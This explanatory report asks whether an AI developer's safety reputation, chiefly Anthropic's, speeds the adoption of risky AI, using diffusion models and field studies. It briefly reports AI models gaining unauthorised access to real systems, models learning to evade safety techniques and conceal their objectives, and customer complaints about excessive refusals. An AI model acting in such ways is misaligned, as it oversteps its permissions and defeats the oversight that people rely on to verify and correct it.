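# Can an AI developer's reputation for safety speed the spread of risky technology?

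## The question and the argument behind it

Researchers who study the diffusion of technology, meaning its spread through a population, have long held that people adopt a new technology sooner when a source they trust vouches for it. In artificial intelligence, a handful of developers have made carefulness part of their public identity, above all Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. Customers who trust such a developer may choose it over a less careful rival. They may also start using AI for work they would otherwise have done without it, and some of the resulting harm could fall on people who never bought anything. The relative size of these two effects matters when judging the strategy of building powerful AI carefully and then selling it.

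Suppose a bank's staff use a chatbot to summarise documents, but the bank has held off from using AI agents, which carry out a series of steps on their own instead of answering one question at a time. It has refused to let software pick up a suspected money-laundering case, gather the records from several internal systems and rank the case for an investigator. Then a supplier that the bank's risk committee regards as careful offers an agent for this job, and the bank signs a contract.

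The bank is imaginary, but in May 2026 FIS, which supplies core software to banks, announced a real financial-crimes agent that it was designing with Anthropic. According to FX News Group's *FIS collaborates with Anthropic to bring agentic AI to banking*, BMO and Amalgamated Bank would be among the first to use it, and FIS's chief executive said that every bank wants "AI that acts, not just assists", from "a trusted provider". PYMNTS's *Barclays, Citadel and BNY Put Anthropic’s Claude to Work* (2026) reports that FIS and Amalgamated expect the agent to cut the time spent on each investigation by about 98 per cent.

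Technology leaders do hesitate to rely on AI agents. Fortune (2025) reported a survey of more than 600 of them in which 6 per cent fully trusted agents to run essential processes from end to end, although 86 per cent expected their companies to invest more in agents over the next two years. In a survey by the consultancy Deloitte, 70 per cent of leaders did not feel they could trust and govern agents. Similar shares complained of scattered data and integration costs, so distrust is one of several obstacles to adoption.

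Some buyers name safety as a reason for choosing an AI developer. Banner Health, which runs 33 hospitals in the western United States, built an internal AI platform on Claude. Its chief technology officer says in Anthropic's *Banner Health battles physician burnout with Claude-powered AI platform* that Banner was "drawn to Anthropic's focus on AI safety". That is a vendor's case study, and it does not describe Banner as having put off using AI until Anthropic's models were available.

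If the bank was about to buy an agent from somebody anyway, its purchase is a gain for safety, because the agent comes from a company that works harder than most to stop its models from misbehaving. But if the bank would otherwise have waited two more years, one more institution now has software acting inside its core systems, its competitors have a reason to follow, and regulators have less time to work out the rules. Nobody can directly observe what the bank would otherwise have done. The medical news service 2 Minute Medicine allows for both possibilities in writing about Anthropic's health products. It says that patients will use AI to interpret their symptoms regardless, so health systems want tools they can supervise, but also that the scale of a large platform can accelerate adoption.

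### Development, release, adoption, diffusion

People who argue about whether a company "speeds up AI" often conflate four things. Development is building a more capable system. Release is the decision to let others use it. Adoption is one user's decision to start using it, and diffusion is the sum of those decisions over time.

A developer can build a model well before it begins to spread through public use, as Anthropic's own history shows. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic says it trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research rather than deploy it publicly. It began deploying Claude once the gap between the model and the public state of the art had narrowed.

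The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a similar distinction between invention, innovation and diffusion. A review in the legal journal Jotwell illustrates it with law firms. Training a new language model is invention, turning the model into a better legal research tool is innovation, and the mass adoption of that tool by law firms is diffusion. A supplier's reputation could matter most during diffusion, when a partner who cannot inspect the model has to decide whether to rely on it.

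Adoption can also deepen within a single customer. Banner had a working prototype less than 30 days after approving the project, and by the end of 2025 it had given all of its roughly 55,000 employees access to the platform. A count of customers would show one adopter at both dates. The count would also be unchanged if a bank moved from summarising documents to delegating whole cases.

Much of the criticism of Anthropic is about whether it pushes the frontier of AI capability forward during development. The question here is mainly about what happens after release. Anthropic raised a version of this worry early, warning in its 2023 essay that safety research could end up hastening "the deployment of dangerous technologies" and committing to work hard to prevent that. It weighed this risk against the risk that cautious researchers would fall too far behind the frontier to study the systems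 that matter.

### Reputation and actual safety

A developer's safety reputation is what buyers and the public believe about how safe its products and conduct are. That belief may be correct. Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*, reports that customers of the software company Salesforce, especially in finance and health care, pressed it to work more closely with Anthropic because they thought Claude was more secure than its competitors. He adds that independent benchmarks support that view.

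A developer's reputation for safety can differ from how safe its technology is, partly because "safety" covers so much. In Anthropic's *Carta Healthcare cuts clinical data processing time by 66% with Claude*, Carta Healthcare, which extracts data from hospital records, says security decided its choice of model. By security it meant privacy protections for patient data and an assurance that nobody would train models on that data. Carta also credits published research on bias and alignment (the study of how to make AI systems follow the goals people intend) with helping it through hospitals' AI reviews. It is sensible for a hospital to care about these things, but knowing about them gives it very little idea of what happens when thousands of institutions hand work to agents within a few years. A buyer who trusts a developer on one kind of safety can easily come to trust it on another, without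 anyone having misled them. When a company does mislead people into thinking that it or its product is safer than it is, this is usually called safety-washing.

A product can also change before customers update their beliefs about its safety. In September 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), Anthropic was trying to dial back some safeguards on Mythos and Fable, two of its most capable models, after customers raised concerns about how often the models refused requests. This may have removed only needless refusals, but a customer relying on Anthropic's general reputation would have had no easy way to tell.

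### Who counts as a safety-branded developer

In this report, a safety-branded developer is one that presents safety as central to its identity and has persuaded much of the public to see it that way. Publishing a safety policy is not enough to qualify, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind also do that.

Anthropic is the developer that best fits the question. Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and five other former OpenAI employees founded it in 2020, according to Kahn, or in 2021, according to *Two Anthropics* (Dubach, 2026). They left OpenAI partly because they thought it was putting too much emphasis on commercial products and too little on safety. According to the 2023 essay, they believed that AI might have an impact comparable to the industrial and scientific revolutions, perhaps within a decade, and that nobody knew how to train very powerful systems to behave well. They also believed that the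 most serious problems might appear only in systems near human level and that some safety methods work only on large models, so safety researchers needed an institution that could build such models itself. Dario Amodei says the founders had no idea at the time how the company would make money.

In November 2026 Anthropic raised $107.3 billion in what PYMNTS describes as the biggest initial public offering in history, and the company says that the ten largest banks in the Fortune 500 are customers. Its description of itself has barely changed. Anthropic (2026) describes its mission as "AI research and products that put safety at the frontier", and one of its executives told Fierce Healthcare's *JPM26* that the company's identity "is built around safety and responsibility" and that this made it a natural fit for medicine.

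The company's legal structure partly supports the same view. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before selling shares, describes a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh stockholders' interests alongside a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, can generally elect a majority of the board. The founders, through their own company, hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other stockholder matters.

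Anthropic also warns investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). Few companies write that about their own product. But the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the filing plays down the danger and tries to "sound as much as possible like a normal company" while claiming a great mission.

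OpenAI held something like the role of the careful developer before Anthropic did. It began in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory, and Anthropic's founders came from its staff. According to Contrary Research, Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, sued it in February 2024, accusing it of putting profit ahead of the public good, and dropped the suit that June. Whatever the merits of his complaint, the role has already passed from one company to another and could do so again.

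### The capabilities at issue

Nobody worries much about the diffusion of better spell-checking. The concern is with four kinds of capability, which overlap in practice.

Autonomous agents come first because the other three increasingly take the form of agents. Anthropic's head of banking told a New York conference in June 2026 that the future lies in agents operating autonomously alongside employees (Ni, 2026, *Stop prompting, start delegating*). Cyber capability is the ability to find and exploit weaknesses in software, which helps both defenders and attackers. Kahn reports that Anthropic's investigators have caught Chinese hackers using Claude to penetrate critical infrastructure networks in Vietnam.

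Anthropic's terms barred the US Department of Defense from using Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The department sought to renegotiate, Anthropic refused, and the department then labelled the company a "supply-chain risk". Dubach recounts that a federal judge granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction in March 2026. The dispute was over those two uses, so it doesn't show how much a careful supplier's presence makes it easier to adopt AI in other military work.

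AI can also automate skilled work. The drug maker Novo Nordisk told Kahn that a system built around Claude could compile a clinical trial report in 10 to 15 minutes, down from 12 to 15 weeks. In its 2023 essay, Anthropic wrote that if its picture of rapid progress was right, "most or all knowledge work may be automatable" before long.

These examples involve two kinds of risk. Per-use risk is the expected harm from one customer's use of one system, such as a wrong drug dose in a patient summary. A developer's safety work can lower this risk. Scale risk depends on how widely or how fast people use a technology, regardless of how well each system behaves. For example, even if Claude compiles a trial report without errors, it still replaces weeks of human work.

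### The argument in six premises

With those terms in place, the case for thinking that a safety reputation can do harm runs as follows.

1. Trust speeds adoption: people and organisations take up a new technology earlier when a source they trust vouches for it.
2. AI buyers respond to a safety reputation, so that a developer known for care gains customers, or deeper use by existing customers, because of it.
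3. Some of the added use is new. It is market expansion, meaning use that would not have happened, or not yet, without that supplier.
4. The new use carries harms which the developer's safety work does not remove.
5. Speed makes those harms worse, because laws, employers, security teams and workers have less time to adjust.
6. Rivals would not have supplied the same thing anyway, at about the same time and in a form that the same buyers would have accepted.

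If all six premises hold, a developer's reputation for safety adds to the harm AI does to society, at least through this one channel. But most of the premises are matters of degree. If only a tenth of the added use is new, or if the trusted supplier brings adoption forward by three months rather than three years, the argument still holds but the effect is small.

Two of the premises are about what would have happened otherwise: whether the bank would have gone without an agent for now, and whether another company would soon have built one good enough to win over the bank's risk committee. These questions need separate answers because the first is about the customer and the second is about the market. A hospital, for example, might have had no plans to use AI this year but still have signed with a rival six months later, once the rival had caught up.

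The argument can hold even if everyone acts in good faith and the reputation is deserved. If anything, it is stronger when the reputation is accurate, because a product that fails less often gives institutions a good reason to drop their caution.

### The opposing argument

The opposing argument is that customers will use AI anyway, so it is better that they use the safest system. It assumes that powerful models are coming whether or not careful companies build them, a claim that Dubach identifies as the first half of Anthropic's founding thesis. A bank that cannot get an agent from a supplier it trusts will eventually accept one from a supplier it trusts less, and in the meantime its employees may paste client records into any chatbot they can open in a browser. If the total amount of use is roughly fixed, a safety reputation can only change whose system people use, and each customer who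 moves to a more careful developer lowers the risk per use without increasing total use. Commercial success also pays for safety research on the most advanced models, and it may start what Anthropic calls a race to the top, in which rivals raise their own standards to compete. A careful developer that held back to avoid speeding the spread of AI would leave its customers to less careful companies. Defenders of this view can accept that trust wins customers, because their own case depends on it. They disagree with the critics about the third premise, which concerns whether those customers would have used AI anyway.

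## How a trusted source shortens the adoption curve

The first premise concerns the speed of adoption, which is different from winning a customer. The usual account of why some innovations spread faster than others comes from Everett Rogers, an American sociologist who first studied why some farmers took up a new weedkiller years before their neighbours. *Diffusion of innovations* (Rogers, 2003), the last edition of his 1962 book, treats the spread of seeds, medicines and machines as the same kind of process. The adoption curve, which plots the share of possible users who have adopted against time, usually looks like a stretched-out S. It climbs slowly while a few people experiment, steepens as others follow them and flattens when hardly anybody is left to persuade.

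Rogers sorts people by when they adopt. He assumes that adoption dates form a bell curve and divides it at fixed distances from the average, which makes the first 2.5 per cent innovators, the next 13.5 per cent early adopters, the next 34 per cent the early majority, the next 34 per cent the late majority and the last 16 per cent laggards. These percentages are true by definition, so the research is in describing the groups. Innovators tend to have enough money to absorb a loss and contacts outside their own community, and their neighbours may think them a little odd. Early adopters are better integrated, and many of them are opinion leaders, people whom others consult before deciding. According to Rogers, adoption speeds up at about the time the opinion leaders adopt.

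Perceived risk explains much of the delay in adopting a new technology. People know roughly what the old technology delivers but can only guess about the new one, and they often lose little by waiting because they can learn from other people's mistakes. Rogers lists five features that shorten the wait: a clear advantage over the old way, a good fit with existing habits and values, simplicity, the chance to try the technology on a small scale, and results that show quickly. People can judge a product for themselves if they can test it cheaply and soon see whether it worked, but when a test is expensive or the results take years, they rely on someone else's judgement, so it matters whom they trust.

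BenYishay and Mobarak (2014), in *Social Learning and Communication*, turn this reasoning into algebra as the basis for an experiment with farmers in Malawi. A farmer earns a known profit, a, from the old method. The new method would earn 1 if he set it up perfectly, but he is unsure how to do that on his own land, and his expected loss from getting it wrong equals the variance of his beliefs about the right set-up, σ². He therefore keeps to the old method as long as 1 − σ² is less than a. Advice from somebody who already knows the new method reduces the variance to

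1 / (1/σ² + ρ²/D²)

where ρ is how precisely the adviser explains it and D is how much the adviser's farm differs from his own. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a is 0.6 and σ² is 0.5. Without advice the new method promises a profit of 0.5, and the farmer waits. If ρ and D both equal 1, advice brings the variance down to 0.33 and the expected profit up to 0.67, so he adopts. If the adviser's farm is twice as different, so that D is 2, the expected profit is only 0.56 and he goes on waiting. The technology is equally good in all three cases. The adviser has only made it less of a gamble, and how much less depends on how far the adviser's experience applies to the listener.

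### The Bass model

In 1969 the marketing scholar Frank Bass wrote the S-curve as an equation, which forecasters still use to predict sales of new products:

dN/dt = (p + qN/M)(M − N)

N is the number of people who have adopted so far and M is the number who eventually will, so M − N is the number who have yet to adopt. dN/dt is the number of new adopters per year. The bracket containing p and q is the rate at which the remaining people adopt. Its constant part, p, covers every influence that does not depend on how many others have adopted, such as advertising, press coverage, a sales call or a buyer's own research. The other part, qN/M, grows with the share who have already adopted, and q sets how strongly they influence the rest.

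In a market of 1,000 eventual users, with p at 0.03 and q at 0.38 per year, people initially adopt at a rate of 3 per cent of 1,000, or 30 a year. Once 500 have adopted, each remaining person's rate is 0.03 plus half of 0.38, or 22 per cent a year, so the 500 who remain are adopting at a rate of 110 a year. All of the acceleration comes from the influence of earlier adopters. The values of p and q are averages that Fareena Sultan, John Farley and Donald Lehmann calculated in 1990 from 213 earlier applications of diffusion models, many of them to consumer durables. Nobody has shown that they describe the spread of AI agents in banks.

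A trusted source could change any of the three parameters. It would raise p if a bank's risk committee signed a contract because it regarded the supplier as careful, instead of waiting to see how other banks fared. It would raise q if it made earlier adopters more persuasive. For example, a bank that hears a competitor is using an agent on fraud cases may be more inclined to follow if the supplier has a good reputation, because the bank is less likely to think the competitor's decision was reckless. It would raise M if it brought in institutions that would never have accepted an agent from anyone else.

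Solving the equation shows that half of the eventual users have adopted after ln(2 + q/p)/(p + q) years, or about 6.6 years for the starting values. The table changes one parameter at a time and counts adopters per 100 eventual users in the original market. The size of each change is illustrative.

| Change | Years until half have adopted | Adopters after 5 years | Adopters after 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
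| None | 6.6 | 33 | 97 |
| p doubled, to 0.06 | 4.8 | 52 | 99 |
| q raised by a quarter, to 0.475 | 5.7 | 41 | 99 |
| M raised by a quarter, to 125 | 6.6 | 41 | 121 |

Doubling p has the largest effect on timing here, partly because it is the largest change. Raising p by a quarter would bring the halfway point to about 6.0 years, a smaller gain than raising q by a quarter. It would also be hard for one company's reputation to double p, since p combines the outside influence of every supplier, newspaper and consultant in the market.

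A higher p or q brings adoption forward, but nearly everyone who will ever adopt has done so by the fifteenth year either way. A larger M adds people who would otherwise never have adopted, without changing the timing for everyone else. Both count as market expansion, but only the increase from a larger M is permanent. The two effects look the same for years, so an observer who counted 41 adopters in year five instead of the expected 33 could not tell whether trust had sped up the market or enlarged it. The field studies that follow mostly stop within three years, so they are much better evidence of whether a trusted source raises early adoption than of how many people eventually adopt.

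Adoption can follow an S-shaped curve even when people don't influence one another, so the curve alone is not evidence of influence. Van den Bulte and Lilien (2001), in *Medical Innovation Revisited*, point out that adoption traces an S without imitation if a product's price falls steadily and the most that people will pay for it follows a bell curve. The same would be true if perceived risk fell steadily and the most risk that institutions would accept followed a bell curve. A supplier with a reputation for safety could then still speed adoption, by lowering perceived risk to each institution's threshold sooner, but someone who fitted the Bass model to the sales figures would attribute the adoption to the influence of early buyers.

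### Doctors, colleagues and salesmen

The best-known evidence that people adopt new products on the word of those they trust comes from a study of an antibiotic. The drug company Lederle launched tetracycline in November 1953, and the sociologists James Coleman, Elihu Katz and Herbert Menzel followed its spread among doctors in four small cities in Illinois. Their interviewers asked 228 doctors to name up to three colleagues they turned to for advice and up to three they discussed medical practice with. The team then searched prescription records to find when each of 125 general practitioners first used the drug, and found that about 87 per cent had done so within 17 months. The sociologists argued in *Medical Innovation* (1966) that the drug had spread from doctor to doctor through these relationships. Their study became a standard example of social contagion, in which one person's adoption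 makes another's more likely.

Adoption can spread from person to person without trust. Burt (1987), in *Social Contagion and Innovation*, reanalysed the same records and argued that doctors had kept pace with rivals in a similar position more than they had followed the friends they talked to. A doctor who adopts to avoid falling behind a rival may not think much of the rival's judgement.

Van den Bulte and Lilien raised the more damaging objection that the original study had left out marketing. Lederle budgeted for 105 mailings to every physician in the United States during the drug's first year and advertised in most of the journals a doctor might read. "We swamped them with Achromycin," one of the company's salesmen recalled, using its brand name for tetracycline. Van den Bulte and Lilien counted the pages of tetracycline advertising in three widely read medical magazines and added the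 counts to the original data, letting each advertisement's effect fade by a quarter every month. When their analysis left out advertising, a doctor whose contacts had all adopted the drug had two to three times the odds of adopting it in a given month as a doctor whose contacts had not. When they included advertising, none of four measures of contagion was statistically significant, but Lederle's advertising was.

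The reanalysis makes it hard to cite the tetracycline data as proof that colleagues persuaded one another, but it does not establish that colleagues had no influence. The advertising measure is the same for every doctor in a given month, and it rose over time along with the number of adopters, so the two are hard to separate in a sample of 121 doctors. Van den Bulte and Lilien also concede that their method does not distinguish hearing of a drug from deciding to prescribe it, and that salesmanship could mask colleagues' part in the decision. The doctors' recollections fit that possibility. In figures that Van den Bulte and Lilien reprint from the original study, 52 per cent had first heard of tetracycline from a salesman and 10 per cent from a colleague, but 28 per cent named a colleague as their last source before adopting and only 5 per cent named a salesman.

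Tetracycline was a poor test of the effects of trust, because it closely resembled antibiotics that doctors already knew, and they could see within days whether a patient was recovering. It did have fewer side effects. In the summer of 1952, after wide press coverage of the dangers of chloramphenicol, an older drug, its share of the broad-spectrum antibiotic market fell from 38 to 5 per cent in four months. Doctors plainly cared about safety and changed drugs because of it, but market shares don't show whether a safer drug also led them to prescribe more antibiotics overall.

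Evidence that doctors influence each other is better for a riskier drug. *Opinion Leadership and Social Contagion in New Product Diffusion* (Iyengar, Van den Bulte and Valente, 2011) examines a new treatment for a chronic and sometimes fatal viral infection. Doctors could not quickly see whether it was working, and little long-term research compared it with its two competitors. Of 193 doctors who answered a survey in San Francisco, Los Angeles and New York, 35 per cent had prescribed it after 17 months. The researchers controlled for the company's monthly sales calls to each doctor and for anything that affected all the doctors in the same month, such as new clinical findings. These controls made their test much stricter than any that could be run on the tetracycline data.

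The study still found contagion, but it depended on how many prescriptions a doctor's contacts were writing. A contact who had merely tried the drug had no detectable effect. Doctors who saw themselves as leaders were less sensitive to what their colleagues did, and the effect was statistically significant only for those in roughly the bottom 43 per cent of self-rated leadership. The effect was also small compared with that of marketing. The study estimated that one more prescription by a contact in the previous month raised the odds that a doctor would adopt the drug by about 1 per cent, while one more sales call raised them by about 45 per cent. According to MSI, a marketing research institute, a related paper by two of the same researchers found signs that doctors both learned about the drug's risks and benefits from one another and conformed to what their colleagues were doing.

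### Villages in India and Malawi

Studies can avoid some of these difficulties by tracking who hears about a technology from whom, and especially by assigning the messenger at random. Banerjee, Chandrasekhar and colleagues (2013), in *The Diffusion of Microfinance*, mapped the social ties in 43 villages in southern India before a lender began offering small loans. The lender first told local figures, such as teachers and shopkeepers, about the loans and asked them to spread the word. More households borrowed in villages where those people happened to be better connected.

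The local figures seem to have produced that result more by spreading awareness of the loans than by building confidence in them. Banerjee and colleagues fitted a model that separates the effect of hearing about the loans from the effect of knowing people who had borrowed. Borrowers were more likely to mention the loans than non-borrowers who knew about them, but information passed on by non-borrowers still accounted for about a third of participation. Once a household knew about the loans, whether its acquaintances had borrowed made no significant difference to its decision. Of the findings, this one applies least to AI, because a bank that is holding off on AI agents has certainly heard of them.

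BenYishay and Mobarak's experiment in Malawi comes closer to testing whom people believe. Working with the agriculture ministry, they chose 168 villages and in 120 of them promoted either planting maize in shallow pits that hold water or a way of making compost from crop residues. Pit planting was almost unknown, and 85 per cent of those who did not use it gave lack of information as the main reason. They randomly assigned each of the 120 villages to learn about its method from a government extension worker, from one "lead farmer" whom the community regarded as a leader, or from five "peer farmers" chosen for being ordinary. Half of the messengers in each group could earn a reward if knowledge in the village rose by 20 percentage points in the first year and adoption by 20 points in the second. The reward was a bicycle, fertiliser or seeds, worth about $80 per village.

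*Promoting Sustainable Farming Practices in Malawi*, a summary by the randomised-trial research centre J-PAL, reports that where peer farmers could earn seeds as a reward, other farmers were 14 percentage points more likely to have tried pit planting than farmers in the comparison villages, who almost never used it. The gain was 7 points with rewarded lead farmers and zero with rewarded extension workers. For composting, the gains were 39, 28 and 13 points respectively. All three kinds of messenger did worse without rewards. Only 39 per cent of unrewarded peer farmers held at least one demonstration or training session, compared with 81 per cent of those who could earn the seeds.

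In the comparison villages, BenYishay and Mobarak found that people rated lead farmers above peer farmers for both trustworthiness and farming skill, and lead farmers also had more social ties. The peer farmers' advantage was that their circumstances were familiar. About 43 per cent of villagers thought the average peer farmer's land was similar in size to their own, against 34 per cent for lead farmers, and the most persuasive peer farmers were those whose farms most resembled their listeners'. Five peer farmers might outdo one lead farmer simply because there are more of them, but rewarded peer farmers also did best among villages with the same number of messengers per inhabitant, which suggests that similarity contributed.

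J-PAL's *Targeting Central Lead Farmers to Boost Agricultural Technology Adoption in Malawi* describes a larger trial in the same country with more discouraging results. Extension workers trained two lead farmers in each of 200 villages, and in some villages researchers used a map of social ties to choose farmers in central positions. According to ATAI, a programme that funds research on agricultural technology, the trained farmers were about 26 percentage points more likely to take up pit planting than comparable farmers without the training. Adoption among everyone else stayed fairly low, and choosing lead farmers by their social ties raised it by only 3 to 4 points more than letting the extension worker choose. Most of that gain came from households that knew both trained farmers, so hearing from one respected neighbour was seldom enough. CDEP's *Barriers to Social Learning Among Smallholder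 Farms* (2022), from a development economics centre at Columbia University, cites other research in which farmers did not even know what their neighbours were growing or how.

### A doctor's face and a doctor's advice

*Does Diversity Matter for Health?* (Alsan, Garrick and Graziani, 2019) describes an experiment in Oakland, California, that measured what people infer from a messenger's identity separately from the effect of meeting the messenger. The team recruited 1,374 Black men at 20 barbershops and two flea markets, and 637 of them took part, according to the health care research firm Advisory Board (2018). Most were older men without a regular doctor. The researchers randomly assigned each man to a Black or a non-Black male doctor, and asked him which preventive services he wanted before and after he met the doctor.

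Before the consultation, when the men had seen only a photograph of the doctor, the two groups chose a similar number of services. Afterwards, men with a Black doctor were much more likely to choose each service, and the gap was widest for the invasive ones. *How Greater Diversity in the Physician Workforce Would Reduce Racial Health Disparities* (The Journal of Blacks in Higher Education, 2018) reports that, in the 2018 version of the study, a Black doctor raised take-up of diabetes screening by 47 per cent and cholesterol screening by 72 per cent.

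These are large effects, from a randomised experiment, on people with reason to be wary. Part of the cause may be that the men and their doctors understood each other better, since the men were also 29 per cent more likely to raise other health problems with a Black doctor. Blood tests are also not a new technology, and more than half of the men who signed up never came, perhaps including the most distrustful. Still, the men's choices changed a great deal after a few minutes of conversation but not after they saw the photograph, which suggests that a good name does not do much by itself.

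### When the trusted source is the seller

Unlike the doctors in Oakland, who had nothing to sell, an AI developer earns money from every customer it convinces, and a sensible buyer will take that into account. People with an interest in the outcome can still be persuasive. In Malawi, farmers who stood to gain from their neighbours' adoption persuaded more people than farmers who did not. But their reward was only a bag of seeds, so the result may not apply to a developer with much more to gain.

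Sellers can clearly speed adoption. Lederle's advertising and the sales calls in the antiviral study had larger measured effects than the influence of colleagues. But both are evidence about sales effort, which a company with a poor reputation can also make. Van den Bulte and Lilien cite earlier research that links a supplier's good reputation to rapid diffusion, but all five firms that sold tetracycline had good reputations among doctors, so that case can't show whether doctors adopt faster from a trusted seller than from a distrusted one. None of these studies varied a seller's reputation while holding its product and marketing constant. They offer a plausible mechanism and some indirect support for the claim that a developer's own good reputation speeds adoption.

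A developer can also reach hesitant buyers through customers who resemble them. Anthropic does this when it publishes Banner Health's account of building on Claude, and FIS did it by naming BMO and Amalgamated Bank as the first users of its financial-crimes agent. If banks behave at all like Malawian farmers or American doctors, another bank's heavy use of an agent will persuade them more than a developer's research on alignment, because it is evidence that the agent works in a bank. The developer's reputation may matter most in winning those first few customers, whom others then imitate. In the Bass model, if a trusted supplier signed up 5 per cent of eventual users at the outset and changed nothing else, half of the market would have adopted after about 5.2 years instead of 6.6.

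Those later adopters don't have to buy from the same supplier. A bank that sees agents working at BMO may conclude that agents are safe enough for banks, then buy a cheaper one from a less careful developer. The first developer's reputation would then have increased the use of AI but not the developer's own sales, so counting its customers would understate the reputation's effect on the spread of AI.

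How much a trusted source speeds adoption depends on the kind of AI. A chatbot that summarises documents has most of the features that made tetracycline spread quickly. It is cheap to try, and a user can check the summary against the original in minutes, so few people need a trusted source before they start. An agent that ranks money-laundering cases is more like the antiviral drug, because the bank may not learn for years which cases it ranked too low. A reputation for safety can speed adoption most where buyers cannot check the results, and that includes many of the autonomous uses that critics worry about most.

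## Whether AI buyers respond to a safety reputation

When a bank cannot check an agent's work for years, it has to rely on what it knows about the company behind the agent. The second premise is that a reputation for safety then affects either which developer the bank picks or whether it uses agents at all. Evidence about the choice of developer is much easier to find, and it is easy to mistake for evidence about the decision to use agents.

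### Goods that buyers cannot inspect

Economists sort goods by when a buyer can judge their quality. In 1970 Phillip Nelson distinguished goods people can judge before they buy, such as a chair, from goods they can judge only by using them, such as a tin of soup. Three years later Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence goods, whose quality the buyer may never learn. For example, a motorist can tell that the car runs after a repair, but not whether the old part needed replacing.

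An AI model is a mixture of all these. A buyer can read the price and the contract in advance, and will know within a week or two whether the model's summaries are any good. Most buyers will never discover whether the model would help a determined attacker or disregard its instructions in some rare situation, because those situations will never arise in their own offices.

Reputation is a weak check on qualities of this kind. Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler argued in 1981 that a seller will keep its promises about quality as long as its good name earns more than it could save by breaking them. The delay before customers find out matters a great deal. Suppose that a reputation for care brings a company an extra profit of g a year, that cutting corners would save it s a year, and that customers learn the truth after T years and stop paying extra. If the company discounts future profits at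 a rate r, staying careful pays only if

g > s(e^(rT) − 1)

With r at 10 per cent, g must exceed about 11 per cent of s if customers find out after one year, and about 172 per cent of s if they find out after ten. If they never find out, no value of g is large enough. A developer may still be careful because its staff believe in being careful, but then its customers are relying on the staff's motives and have little power to punish a lapse.

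Buyers can look for signals of those motives. A signal is informative if a careless company would find it harder to send than a careful one would. Michael Spence applied this logic to job applicants' degrees in 1973. Publishing a safety policy is about as hard for a careless company as for a careful one. Giving up revenue, as Anthropic did when it refused the Pentagon's terms, is more convincing, although a company might also do that because it expects to gain more customers than it loses. Anthropic also presents its legal form as a signal. On the cover of its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), it says that its status as a public benefit corporation is consistent with its commitment to AI safety. But signals that reassure customers can alarm shareholders, and Mowshowitz thinks the original filing played down how much the company is willing to sacrifice for safety.

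Certification, in which an outsider checks the product and vouches for it, would make buyers less dependent on the seller's word. Researchers disagree on whether it works. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), a study of labels for AI systems, cites one experiment in which trust labels raised users' trust in AI and another, by Wischnewski and colleagues, that found no evidence of this. Similar research on online shops found no effect in 2008 but a strong one some years later. One possible explanation, which *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) takes from earlier work, is that a label helps a system that people doubt but adds nothing once they find it trustworthy. If so, an outside certificate would do less for Anthropic than for a developer whom buyers distrust.

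Without a widely accepted certificate, buyers rely on the brand, and one brand can cover very different products. A company that has used Claude to draft emails for a year has learned something about Anthropic, but almost nothing about how a Claude agent behaves with access to customer accounts. A shared name gives the developer a reason to look after every product, since a scandal in one would hurt the others. But it also encourages buyers to trust products and terms they have not examined.

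### What buyers mean by "safe"

Buyers who ask for safe AI may want reliable output, protection for their data and legal position, or a low risk of catastrophe. These goals differ in how easily a buyer can check them and in who suffers if the developer fails to meet them.

Reliable output means correct answers and code that works. Mistakes mostly harm the buyer, who can find many but not all of them. *Mapping the Trust Terrain* (Khati, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on software engineers' trust in AI, cites work in which programmers often failed to recognise insecure code from AI assistants and were more likely to accept suggestions without much scrutiny when the flaws were subtle.

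Data and legal protection covers matters such as who can read a hospital's prompts, where the logs are stored and who is liable for a breach. A customer's lawyers and security staff can check much of this by reading contracts and auditing systems, and a regulator may fine the customer for their mistakes.

Catastrophic risk is different. If a model helped someone build a biological weapon or escaped its developer's control, the harm would fall on millions of people, almost none of whom had bought the model. A hospital that paid extra for a model with a lower risk of catastrophe would get only a tiny share of the benefit, so it has little commercial reason to pay, even if it understands the risk perfectly. A reputation for safety therefore probably wins customers mainly by suggesting that the developer's models are reliable and handle data well, even if the developer earned that reputation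 through its concern about catastrophe.

Social scientists also distinguish trust in what a technology does from trust in the people who make it. Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, describe a 2023 study by Yang and colleagues in which Americans who trusted scientists to develop AI responsibly were more supportive of its development. That is some reason to think the public cares about developers' character, although supporting AI development is very different from buying a product.

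### When a reputation outruns the facts

Safety-washing means deliberately misleading people about how safe a product or company is. The term follows "greenwashing", which the essay *Beware safety-washing* illustrates with hotels that asked guests to reuse towels for the sake of the environment and saved money on laundry. An AI company could similarly focus on whichever kind of safety is convenient. It could talk about safety when it means that its chatbot is inoffensive, or show journalists a safety team that has little power inside the company. *Beware safety-washing* warns that people may then work for or fund harmful projects by mistake, and that companies that can get credit for safety with little effort will have less reason to do the harder work.

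A developer's reputation for safety can also be better than it deserves without anyone being deceptive, because customers are slow to update their beliefs. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Such disclosures help keep a reputation accurate, but only among customers who follow the news closely enough to revise their opinion.

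The developer may not know the facts either. Nolan reports that Anthropic's prospectus describes models getting better at evading some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. The company warns that its ability to measure how well aligned its models are "may decline as a result". If that happens, a sincere developer could keep a reputation it earned with earlier models without being able to verify that its newer models deserve it.

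### What wins customers for Anthropic

Anthropic says in its prospectus that its "safety-focused positioning" attracts enterprises. The company faces legal penalties for misleading investors, so the statement is stronger evidence than an advertisement. But Anthropic doesn't quantify the effect, and any company selling shares would rather describe its principles as an asset than as an expense. Testimony from Banner Health and from Salesforce's customers shows that some buyers cite safety, but not how many would have chosen Claude anyway.

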